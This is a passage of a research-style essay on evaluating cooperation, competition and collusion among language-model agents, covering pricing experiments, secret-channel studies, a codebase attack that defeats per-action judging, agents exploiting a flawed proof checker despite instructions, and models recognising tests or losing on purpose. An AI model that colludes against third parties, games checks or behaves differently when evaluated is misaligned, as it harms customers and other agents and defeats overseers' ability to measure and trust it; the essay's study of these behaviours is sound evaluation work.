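The totals are harder to interpret. The agents are told to maximise their own payoff, but the score for the Prisoner's Dilemma also rewards cooperation, so it mixes ability with willingness. In an auction where bidders can conspire, the scoring penalises collusion but rewards a cartel for holding together. In the hidden-traitor game, all four measures reward catching traitors or completing missions, so a skilled traitor would lower its own score.

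Claude Opus 4.5 is both the judge and a contestant. Xie and colleagues report that the main findings held with a different judge and that they found no significant favouritism. But the judge can assess only the reasons an agent states, so it would miss any plans that an agent leaves out of its notes.

### Hidden roles

M3-Bench includes Werewolf, a game of nightly killings and daily votes that needs a separate win rate for each role. In the recommended version, two werewolves face five other players, one of whom can inspect a player each night. The werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

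Suppose every vote removes a player at random. After the first night, six players remain, and the vote removes a werewolf one time in three. If it removes a villager instead, the werewolves win the following night. If it removes a werewolf, four players are left for the second vote, and the villagers need it to remove the other werewolf, which happens one time in four. The villagers therefore win 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8%, of games, and the werewolves win 92%.

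An agent that wins 60% of its games as a werewolf is doing badly against random voters, while one that wins 40% as a villager is doing much better than random voting would. A win rate combined across roles would hide this and would depend on how often the agent played each role. With random votes, a player would win 50% of its games if it were a werewolf in half of them, but only 29% if it were a werewolf in a quarter. The main results of M3-Bench give each model a single set of Werewolf scores for all its roles. People had the highest action score, 87, and the best model had 84.

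Even separate win rates can be misleading if a team can win in more than one way. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language models in Among Us, where crewmates do jobs while hidden impostors try to eliminate them. The crew wins by ejecting every impostor or by finishing all its jobs. A crew that finishes its jobs quickly can win without detecting any lies, so the evaluator has to record how each game ended.

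Hidden-role games also leave out much of what a coalition test needs. The rules assign the teams, so players don't choose partners or decide how to share the gains. A werewolf's lies are part of the game, like bluffs in poker, so they show skill at deception but aren't betrayals.

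## Testing for collusion against third parties

Players who conspire as werewolves in the game Werewolf wrong nobody, but shops that fix prices harm their customers. Both take much the same skills, so an evaluator can't identify collusion by measuring how well agents work together. The evaluator has to show that their cooperation left a third party worse off or broke a rule.

To show a loss, the evaluator needs a comparison run in which the agents can't or don't collude. Suppose five agents divide up some jobs, and the evaluator gives two of them a private channel. The points in this table are invented.

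| Run | Each of the pair | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private channel | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Private channel, better teamwork | 13 | 10 | 56 |
| Private channel, collusion | 13 | 8 | 50 |

To detect collusion, the evaluator has to compare what the other three earn with what they earned before the channel existed. The pair's gain isn't enough, because each member gains 3 points in both of the lower rows. The total isn't enough either, because it is the same in the last row as in the first.

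Breaking a rule against coordination can be enough to count as collusion. If two bidders exchange their bids in an auction that forbids it, they have colluded even if the exchange doesn't change the price the seller gets. The evaluator should check that both bidders knew the rule.

### Told to, offered the chance, or unprompted

"Do these agents collude?" is really three questions, and each needs its own test.

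| Question | What the evaluator does | What a yes shows |
|---|---|---|
| Can they collude when told to? | Orders some agents to gain at the others' expense | Capability |
| Do they collude when offered the chance? | Offers a secret advantage that they are free to refuse | Willingness to take an opportunity |
| Do they collude unprompted? | Sets an ordinary task and never mentions collusion | A tendency that could appear in normal use |

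The answers can differ for the same model. For example, an agent may accept a secret channel and use it only for small talk.

### An index for markets

In a market, the third party is the customer, and the sellers' profits give a convenient measure:

Index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what sellers earn when each sets its best price in response to the others' prices. The monopoly profit is what they would earn if a single owner set all the prices to maximize their total profit. If sellers earn 7, and would earn 2 under competition and 10 under a monopoly, the index is (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.625, which means they have captured 62.5% of the extra profit available from not competing.

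*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a simulated market in which both benchmarks can be calculated from a formula. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Customers choose one of the two products or buy neither. With the paper's demand formula, the index works out as follows.

| Price that both firms charge | Units each sells | Profit each earns | Index |
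|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competition) | 47.1 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 1.63 | 44.9 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.7 | 1 |
| 2.20 | 23.7 | 28.4 | 0.53 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two choices. When both firms charge 1.92, either can raise its profit from 33.7 to about 41 for one round by cutting its price to 1.66, which leaves the other with about 20. High prices therefore last only if each firm expects that cutting its price would lose it money later.

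The table also shows a weakness of the index. Prices of 1.63 and 2.20 get nearly the same score, although customers are much worse off at 2.20. An evaluator should therefore publish prices as well as profits.

### High prices without a word

In the experiment, a separate agent set each firm's price for 300 rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4, now an old model. They saw both firms' recent prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves, but they couldn't send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion to collude and no indication that the rival was also an AI system. The experiment therefore tests whether agents collude unprompted.

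Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version added an instruction to avoid anything that undermines profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive options and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, both versions produced prices and profits above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level, which means an index near 1.

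A seller may also charge too much because it is bad at pricing. An agent that doesn't realise a lower price would bring in customers will keep its price high without considering its rival. To guard against this, the researchers chose a model that had priced well as the only seller. They also asked agents with the first version whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and the agents consistently said yes.

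The agents' reactions to each other look more like collusion than incompetence. On average, when one agent raised or lowered its price, its rival then did the same, and the effect faded over several rounds. This pattern rewards high prices and punishes low ones, and it was stronger with the instructions that led to higher prices.

To find out whether fear of a price war kept prices up, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans contain "price war" or "pricing war", so an evaluator who had only searched the plans for signs of collusion would have found very little.

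The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, so they aren't specific to GPT-4.

### What equal prices don't prove

Anthropic's August 2026 study included a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public price list. Anthropic describes both results as collusion.

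The evidence of collusion is strong for the agents with a private channel, because they put their agreement in writing. Equal prices alone are much weaker evidence, because competition can also produce them. One agent gave the wholesale price as 10. If the sellers offer identical goods and customers buy the cheapest, competition pushes every price down towards 10.

Agents can set equal prices, even far above 10, without colluding. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, and an agent may match a rival's price just to keep its customers. Anthropic's description doesn't include the profits from this game, so nobody can calculate the index from it.

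An evaluator could distinguish the explanations with two further runs. In one, the agents can't see the public list. If their prices still match, it is probably because they think alike. In the other, the evaluator takes control of one agent and cuts its price for a single round. If the others undercut it for a while and then return to the old high price, they are behaving as if they enforced an agreement. This doesn't prove that they made one, since agents can learn such a pattern without anything like a promise. A definition of collusion based on harm would count both cases.

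Agents can also collude while charging different prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products divided the market between them. Testing only for matching prices would miss this.

### A private channel inside a team

In a team, the third party is usually another member or the person who assigned the work. *Colosseum* tests for collusion by giving two members a private channel. In one task, the agents divide up software jobs. They differ in skills and spare time, so the same job takes some of them more effort than others. After a few rounds of discussion, each agent claims one job or none. The team earns points for finishing jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for duplicate claims.

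The main experiment compared three conditions across 19 models. In the control, all agents used one public channel. In the second, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint about how to use it. In the third, the two agents with the private channel were also instructed to maximise their joint reward.

The researchers scored both the agents' actions and their messages. For actions, they calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the others' average regret minus the pair's average regret. If the pair could have earned 2 more points each and the others 6 more each, the advantage is 4. For messages, GPT-5.4 rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

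| Compared with the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair had a larger advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven of 19 is little more than chance would produce, since about half the models would show a larger advantage even if the channel had no effect. On average, the private channel alone made the agents' talk somewhat more suspicious, raising its rating by 0.51 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). It also raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but that interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there is no reliable sign that their actions became more suspicious. The paper's abstract says that most models show a propensity to collude when they get a secret channel, which is more than the results for actions support.

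Even the change in talk is hard to interpret. On one of the judge's scales, a rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of unprompted talk, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests avoiding duplicates. An extra channel may just help two agents coordinate better, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication. A useful control would give the pair an extra channel that everyone else can read.

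GPT-4.1-mini did seem to act on its private channel. The researchers increased its runs from 10 to 50 and found that the channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they had picked this model because it scored high in the first 10 runs, and the 50 seem to include those 10, so the estimate is probably too high.

Agents told to collude sometimes planned to do so but failed to carry it out. Pairs running on Kimi-K2 gained little even when they chose first. They passed over better options, which points to a lack of skill. More aggressive instructions don't necessarily help. Pairs gained a larger advantage from a plain request to maximise their joint reward than from prompts that encouraged deception. Evaluators who want to know what agents can do should therefore try several wordings.

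Successful collusion also depends on opportunity. In a hospital task, some agents ran departments and another controlled the supplies. When groups tried to gain an advantage, those that included the supplies agent usually succeeded, while those made up only of departments often failed. The successful groups left the hospital's overall result about as good as in normal runs, so a manager who watched only that result wouldn't have noticed them.

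### Accepting an unfair advantage

*Colosseum* gives two agents a private channel, so it can't show whether they would have chosen to have one. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested this by offering an agent in a four-player game either a secret channel or secret strategic advice. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

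The researchers made 500 standard offers of each tool to the smallest models and 100 to the larger ones. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every standard offer, but both changed their answers when the wording changed.

| Offer | Qwen2.5-72B: channel | Qwen2.5-72B: advice | Claude Sonnet 4.5: channel | Claude Sonnet 4.5: advice |
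|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described as secret and unfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral description | 58% | 90% | 100% | 49% |

The neutral description still said that the tool was private and exclusive, but left out the words about unfairness. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools under neutral wording. When the wording of the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to 16% or less, while three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half the time.

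Accepting a neutrally described offer is weaker evidence that an agent is willing to collude than accepting one described as unfair, since the agent may see a private channel as an ordinary tool. But it may matter more for safety, because someone who wants to recruit an agent into a scheme has no reason to call the scheme unfair.

Zeng and Rudzicz also offered tools that were available to all players equally. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these every time, so it had distinguished fair offers from unfair ones. Claude refused the fair tools as well, so its refusals of the unfair ones are weaker evidence of a sense of fairness. Without the fair offers, both models would have scored perfectly.

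The agents' goal affected some models' behaviour. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice every time when instructed to maximise its survival and points, but only 14% of the time without that instruction. It accepted the secret channel every time, with or without the instruction.

An agent can accept a tool without going on to collude. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of advice, but only 3% of those offers led to an alliance, because it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time and Claude always refused.

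In a test of what happens once an alliance has formed, four small models played Liar's Bar. Players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. After two players got a secret channel, they challenged 30.7% of the claims they could have, compared with 97.6% in games without it. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

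The other game, Cleanup, gives clearer evidence of harm to outsiders. Players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a shared river, and they can also freeze each other for a few turns. Once two players had a secret tool, they kept earning points while the other players' scores largely stopped rising.

Giving agents strategic advice is a poorer test of what they do by themselves, because the advice in Liar's Bar included not challenging their partner. The gameplay results also come from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which accepted every standard offer. These results don't show how a larger model would use the tools.

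### Pairs set up to collude

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can collude when someone sets them up to do it. Its software lets researchers run the same attack in different kinds of work. In one task, several agents fixed faults in a shared codebase while two of them worked together on an attack. The pair succeeded in 30% of runs (95% interval 19% to 44%). A single agent working for an attacker succeeded in 72%, but the two attacks may not have been equally difficult.

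Judging each action separately helped much less against the pair than against the lone attacker. A collusion test therefore has to score the combined effect of the agents' actions.

The researchers also used *Colosseum*'s job-sharing task, where colluding pairs gained no measurable advantage with any model or arrangement the team tested. In one set of runs, members of the pair earned 6.1 points less on average than the other agents. The pairs may have lacked the skill to collude, or the task may offer little to gain from it. An evaluator can find out by calculating the best result a perfectly coordinated pair could get. If that is hardly better than an equal share, even expert colluders would score near zero.

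*ORBIT* defines the pair's advantage as its members' average reward minus everyone else's. In the invented five-agent example, the advantage is positive for both better teamwork (3) and collusion (5), so a positive score doesn't show that anyone lost reward. To show that, the evaluator also needs the others' rewards from the run without the private channel.

### Do more capable models collude more?

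A July 2025 report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, warns that safety scores are gradually declining among newly released models in several areas, including collusion. This does not necessarily mean that the risk of collusion grows as models become more capable.

The report doesn't make so strong a claim. It assigns a risk level in every area except collusion, which it treats as a risk of whole systems that can't be judged from capability alone. Its collusion test has several agents work together to defraud people of money or sensitive information. Succeeding at fraud takes persuasion and planning as well as willingness to take part, so models could score as more dangerous on such a test without being any more willing. Newer models also aren't always more capable, and the 18 models in the report ranged from small open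 ones to leading commercial ones.

If anything, the evidence suggests that larger models are less willing to collude. In *Colosseum*, smaller models showed more unprompted collusion in their actions than larger ones, but the overall effect was too uncertain to give this much weight. In the secret-tools study, the ethical concerns deterred the larger models far more than most of the smallest ones. Size made no consistent difference with the standard offer. The Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters always accepted it, as did the small Qwen2.5, but the large Qwen2.5 always refused.

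Results from pricing agents do not support a simple trend in either direction. GPT-5.2 charged more than the competitive price, as GPT-4 had years earlier.

More capable models could still cause more damage when they do collude, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests. To test the July 2025 claim properly, an evaluator would need to measure many models in the same setting and report separately how often each model agrees to collude and how much others lose when it does. Otherwise, a model that colludes rarely but effectively could get the same score as one that colludes often but ineffectively.

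### One hundred agents and a flawed proof checker

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had 71 mathematical problems to solve by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could use a public board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for reporting faults. They were instructed not to cheat.

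After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one discovered that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside a proof. This made a hard statement trivial, and the automatic checker accepted the proof. The trick spread in about 27 minutes, and the agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated from the start | 9 |
| Began honestly, then cheated | 5 |
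| Raised the alarm | 24 |
| Never noticed the trick | 62 |

Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, but 62 had no chance to. Of the 38 that knew about the trick, 37% used it and 63% raised the alarm. All these agents were copies in one connected group, so their choices weren't independent, and another run might turn out quite differently.

Only some of the cheating was collusion. Agents that sent the trick to others in private messages helped them break a rule, but agents that copied it from the library may not have cooperated with anybody. The cheating agents also competed with each other, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. The honest agents were the harmed third party, because false proofs closed problems they were still trying to solve.

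Agents used the same channels to spread the trick and to warn others about it. One agent found the trick in the library after losing a difficult problem, then warned others in private messages and filed fault reports. Another confirmed that false proofs could pass the checker and posted a warning on the public board. Closing these channels might have slowed the cheating, but it would also have stopped agents from reporting it. An evaluator who tests whether fewer channels reduce collusion should therefore also count the warnings lost.

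Raising the alarm didn't save the remaining problems, because the agents who raised it couldn't remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was watching the fault reports as they came in. Some agents stopped working in protest, which would have lowered their scores on any measure that counted only solved problems.

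## Checking that the scores measure two abilities

Suppose an evaluator gives 30 agents a cooperation score and a competition score, and the agents near the top of one list are also near the top of the other. The two scores may be measuring the same thing. Both helping a partner and bargaining with a rival require an agent to work out what the other side wants, plan ahead and make itself understood, so an agent that reasons better should do better at both. If reasoning ability fully explains why the two scores rise together, an ordinary reasoning test could replace them.

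### One ability or two?

Psychologists have had this problem with people. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of general mental alertness. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) re-examined three parts of each test using correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two scores are unrelated. The three social parts had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other and 0.42 with the mental-alertness parts that used the same kind of task, such as vocabulary, so on average they predicted mental alertness better than they predicted each other.

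Language models may be an even harder case, because many of their test scores rise together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that one number per model accounted for about 71% of the variation in 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

General ability also seems to matter in games. In *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models played 22 games against each other. Their ratings in hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, correlated at 0.81 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They correlated at 0.90 with scores on ToMBench, a test of inferring what characters in a story know and believe.

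The two abilities are clearly separate in specialised programs. A chess program can beat every human without being able to cooperate with anyone. Hanabi agents that played equally well with their own copies differed widely in how well they played with unfamiliar partners. The dispute is about whether the abilities are also separate in general-purpose models, which learn both from much the same text.

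SocialGym also offers some support for two abilities in these models. Ratings in its four economic games, which include bargaining and paying into a common fund, had a correlation of −0.05 with MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, came first in three of the 22 games. SocialGym reports that noise in the ratings is too small to explain why the economic games rank the models differently. But with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.6. The economic games also require both cooperation and competition, so the results suggest that something besides general knowledge matters but don't show what it is.

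*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a sharper contrast. Across 25 models and 38 games, an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that cooperated more didn't demand less in bargaining.

This is good evidence that the scores measure two separate tendencies, but weak evidence that they measure two separate abilities. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A newer model is unlikely to have lost the ability to cooperate, so the change probably comes from how OpenAI trained it. Also, when every model gets nearly the same competition score, that score can hardly correlate with anything, even if the two abilities are closely related.

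### Two abilities and two methods

Campbell and Fiske's test requires the evaluator to measure each ability in at least two ways. Suppose an evaluator uses a negotiation with side payments and a tank game. In the negotiation, cooperation is measured as value created and competition as value claimed. In the tank game, cooperation is measured as points earned with a partner and competition as points earned against an opponent. Each agent then has four scores, which give six correlations between pairs of scores. The table shows three invented sets of results.

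| Scores compared | What they share | Pass | Fail: task skill | Fail: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in both tasks | Ability | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Competition in both tasks | Ability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Both abilities in the negotiation | Task | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Both abilities in the tank game | Task | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Cooperation in the negotiation, competition in the tank game | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
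| Competition in the negotiation, cooperation in the tank game | Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

In the "Pass" column, scores for the same ability on different tasks agree more closely than scores for different abilities, even those from the same task. For example, an agent's cooperation score in the negotiation predicts its cooperation score in the tank game better than it predicts its competition score in any task.

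In the "task skill" column, agents that do well at one half of a task also do well at the other half, but their scores on one task only weakly predict their scores on the other. The scores mostly reflect skill at negotiating and skill at driving tanks. In the last column, every score correlates with every other. An evaluator who had looked only at the two cooperation scores would have seen a correlation of 0.70 and thought the test had succeeded.

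Campbell and Fiske also expect the correlations between abilities to follow the same pattern across methods. The evaluator needs to measure at least three abilities to check this. General reasoning is a natural third, and a solo version of each task could measure it.

A shared method can make two tests' scores agree more than a shared ability does. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Tests of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well as tests of the same capability. The researchers didn't control for general ability, which may explain part of this. In a smaller set of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). When the researchers grouped formats only by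 whether a language model did the scoring, format predicted agreement even more strongly and concept hardly at all.

Cooperation tests are especially prone to this problem because evaluators often ask a language model to rate teamwork but count wins to measure competition. The two scores could diverge just because one comes from the model's ratings, and evaluators might mistake that for evidence of two abilities.

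### Removing general ability

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree among agents with the same general ability. Let r be the correlation between the cooperation and competition scores, and let a and b be their correlations with general ability:

Partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If the two scores correlate at 0.6 and each correlates at 0.7 with general ability, the result is:

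(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.49)(1 − 0.49)) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22

General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.49, so it accounts for most of the original 0.6.

The evaluator also has to control for general ability when comparing scores that should agree. Suppose two cooperation scores correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each correlates at 0.7 with general ability. Their partial correlation is 0.21/0.51, or about 0.41. This is higher than their partial correlation of 0.22 with the competition score, which supports the idea of two abilities. If the partial correlation between the two cooperation scores had also fallen to 0.22, that support would have disappeared.

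This calculation requires many agents. With ten, the 95% interval around 0.22 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, and the evaluator needs about 85 agents for the interval to exclude 0.

The result also depends on how the evaluator measures general ability. A poor measure leaves some general ability in both scores, so they look more alike than they should. But if the measure includes reasoning about other people, controlling for it removes part of what makes an agent good at cooperating. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the main factor in benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size, and introduced a statistical model that separates size from capabilities. An evaluator of open models, whose sizes are public, could check whether cooperation and competition scores are still correlated among models of similar size.

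Noise can make two scores look independent when they aren't. Suppose the true correlation between them is 0.8, but repeating either test gives results that correlate at only 0.5 with the first results. The observed correlation between the two scores would then be about 0.4. A low correlation is therefore evidence of two abilities only if each test gives similar results when repeated.

### What researchers have checked so far

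The worry about general ability became prominent through safety tests. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into one score, then correlated these scores with the models' results on safety tests. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and the researchers treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

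The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations. It was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventures, and −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, or repeating back a user's preferred answer. Higher scores meant better behaviour in all three, so more capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse on the other two tests. That fits the distinction between capability and propensity, though Ren and colleagues warn against guessing a test's correlation from its description.

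Reasoning helps agents cooperate, so scores on a sound test of cooperative ability can correlate highly with general ability. That correlation becomes a problem when someone presents the scores as evidence of a separate social skill.

Later work shows that a small sample of models can easily give a misleading correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for agents. Two of the scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

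Wang and colleagues also calculated partial correlations controlling for general ability, which they measured with two knowledge tests. Two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests still correlated at 0.72, although the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Two good tests of cooperative ability should also correlate after this adjustment.

Nobody seems to have published the full set of checks for cooperation and competition scores. Yadav and colleagues compared cooperation with general ability but didn't measure competition. SocialGym comes closest, reporting Elo ratings for 18 competitive games and, separately, win rates for its four cooperation and coordination games. But neither measure shows how much the agents earned together, so running Campbell and Fiske's test would require the joint payoffs.

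*MINDGAMES* (2026) could be another source of data. It rates agents in cooperative games and games of deception on the same platform and provides complete records of play.

An experiment could reduce the need for dozens of models. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests changing a model's personality traits and checking whether a safety score moves while general ability stays constant. To study abilities instead, an evaluator could train one copy of a model on cooperative tasks and another on contests, then test both copies on new tasks of each kind. If each copy improved mainly on the kind of task it had practised, and their general scores stayed the same, this would be direct evidence that the two abilities can develop separately.

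### Other ways the scores mislead

Even if the correlations look right, a score can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with general ability.

| Problem | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the game from training | It plays worse when the payoffs change | Use new games, and payoffs that make the textbook answer wrong |
| The wording affects the agent's choices | The score changes with the story, although the payoffs don't | Try several wordings and publish the spread |
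| The agent is too weak to pursue a goal | Its choices look random or ignore the payoffs | Compare it with random play and test it alone |
| The agent recognises the test | It mentions a test or behaves differently in a more realistic setting | Make the task resemble ordinary work |
| There are too few runs | The ranking changes when the evaluator repeats the test | Add runs and publish intervals |

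In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli points out that the classic games probably appear in models' training data. Affonso gave the moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma neutral labels such as "Option J" to disguise them. But the example in the paper keeps the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a model might still recognise the game.

An evaluator could raise the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate would then do better by cooperating too. If it still defects, arguing that defecting always gives a higher score, it is repeating the answer to the original game. Keeping some scenarios secret, as the organisers of the Concordia contest did, also helps prevent agents from repeating learned answers.

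A prompt's wording can affect an agent's behavior as much as the game's rules do. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents in two economic games tended to cooperate rather than settle into the selfish equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and the context wasn't zero-sum, but it notes that these results depend on the prompt. In the secret-tools study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing a secret channel to accepting it when given a neutral description. An average can hide such swings. If one agent scores 80, 50 and 20 under three wordings and another scores 55, 50 and 45, both average 50, but the second is much more predictable.

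Tilli also warns that an agent may look cooperative only because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, in which case a more capable successor might behave differently. In most of SocialGym's hidden-role games, the smallest models did not reliably beat chance at voting for hidden opponents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that language models sometimes failed to produce any meaningful output. Such failures are less of a worry with leading models, as the organised break-in at Hugging Face suggests, but companies also use small models because they are cheap.

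Agents that recognise a test are harder to deal with. Tilli cites studies from 2024 and 2025 on models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. She considers the risk especially serious in simulations that look nothing like an agent's usual work. Recognition mainly distorts measures of willingness, but an agent could also lose a contest on purpose to seem less capable. An evaluator can search the agent's notes for mentions of a test, but the agent may recognise one without writing this down. The evaluator can also remove signs of a test, such as invented company names, one at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

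*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) had models play each level of its arcade-style games five times, and no difference in win rates between two models remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In one comparison, one model won all five games and the other won none, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the models were equally good. But the benchmark compares so many pairs that a few will differ this much by luck.

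An evaluator who wants to know how two scores are related can't make up for having too few agents by running each one more times. For the same reason, Anthropic couldn't establish from its few models that social conduct varies independently of capability.

### Testing components instead of whole scenarios

Tilli doubts that more Prisoner's Dilemma tests will help much. Simple games are easy to interpret but predict behaviour in complex settings poorly, while complex scenarios make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning. She proposes measuring individual properties of agents instead, and lists 27 in five groups. The table gives an example from each group. The tests in the last column are illustrations and not part of her proposal.

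| Group | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Preferring to end up better off than others | Offer a choice between 5 points each, and 4 for the agent and 1 for the other player |
| Understanding itself and others | Judging whom to trust | Show the agent several partners' records and ask whom it would lend to |
| Communication and commitment | Making credible promises | Let the agent put up a deposit that it loses if it breaks its word |
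| Norms | Punishing those who cheat others | Let the agent pay to fine a player who cheated someone else |
| Strategy | Resisting exploitation | Measure how far a trained opponent can push its payoff down |

Some of these properties are capabilities, others are propensities, and many can be either, so the evaluator still has to distinguish the two. Tilli includes the ability to make threats because it helps predict what will happen when agents meet, and doesn't claim that every property on the list is desirable.

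Her proposal involves two kinds of research. One measures how far an agent has a property, and the other examines how that property affects the results when agents interact. As an example of the second, she cites the study that introduced GovSim, the simulation of shared resources. Agents used the resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

Evaluators can test a single property with many tasks, which makes it easier to separate that property from the effects of reasoning and wording. They can also see how a tendency changes as models become more capable. Some of the tasks may also be harder to recognise as tests. For instance, deciding which of three suppliers deserves credit looks like ordinary office work.

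Component scores could also help explain a correlation between cooperation and competition. Understanding what others want should help with both partners and rivals, whereas resistance to exploitation matters mainly with rivals. If the two overall scores correlate only because both depend on understanding others, the correlation should disappear once the evaluator removes that component. This would identify the part of general reasoning that the scores had in common.

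Tilli admits that her approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties. If researchers neglect or misunderstand an important one, their earlier analysis may become obsolete. Many of the properties overlap, and an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. She would therefore still have researchers test whole scenarios, predicting from the agents' properties how an interaction will turn out and then running it to see whether they were right.

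The components need Campbell and Fiske's test as much as the two overall scores do. Measuring all 27 properties by two methods would give 54 scores and 1,431 correlations, and with only a few dozen models, some of those correlations would be high by chance. It would be more practical to start with three or four properties, such as judging whom to trust and resisting exploitation, and check whether they predict the results of a negotiation that wasn't used to choose the properties.
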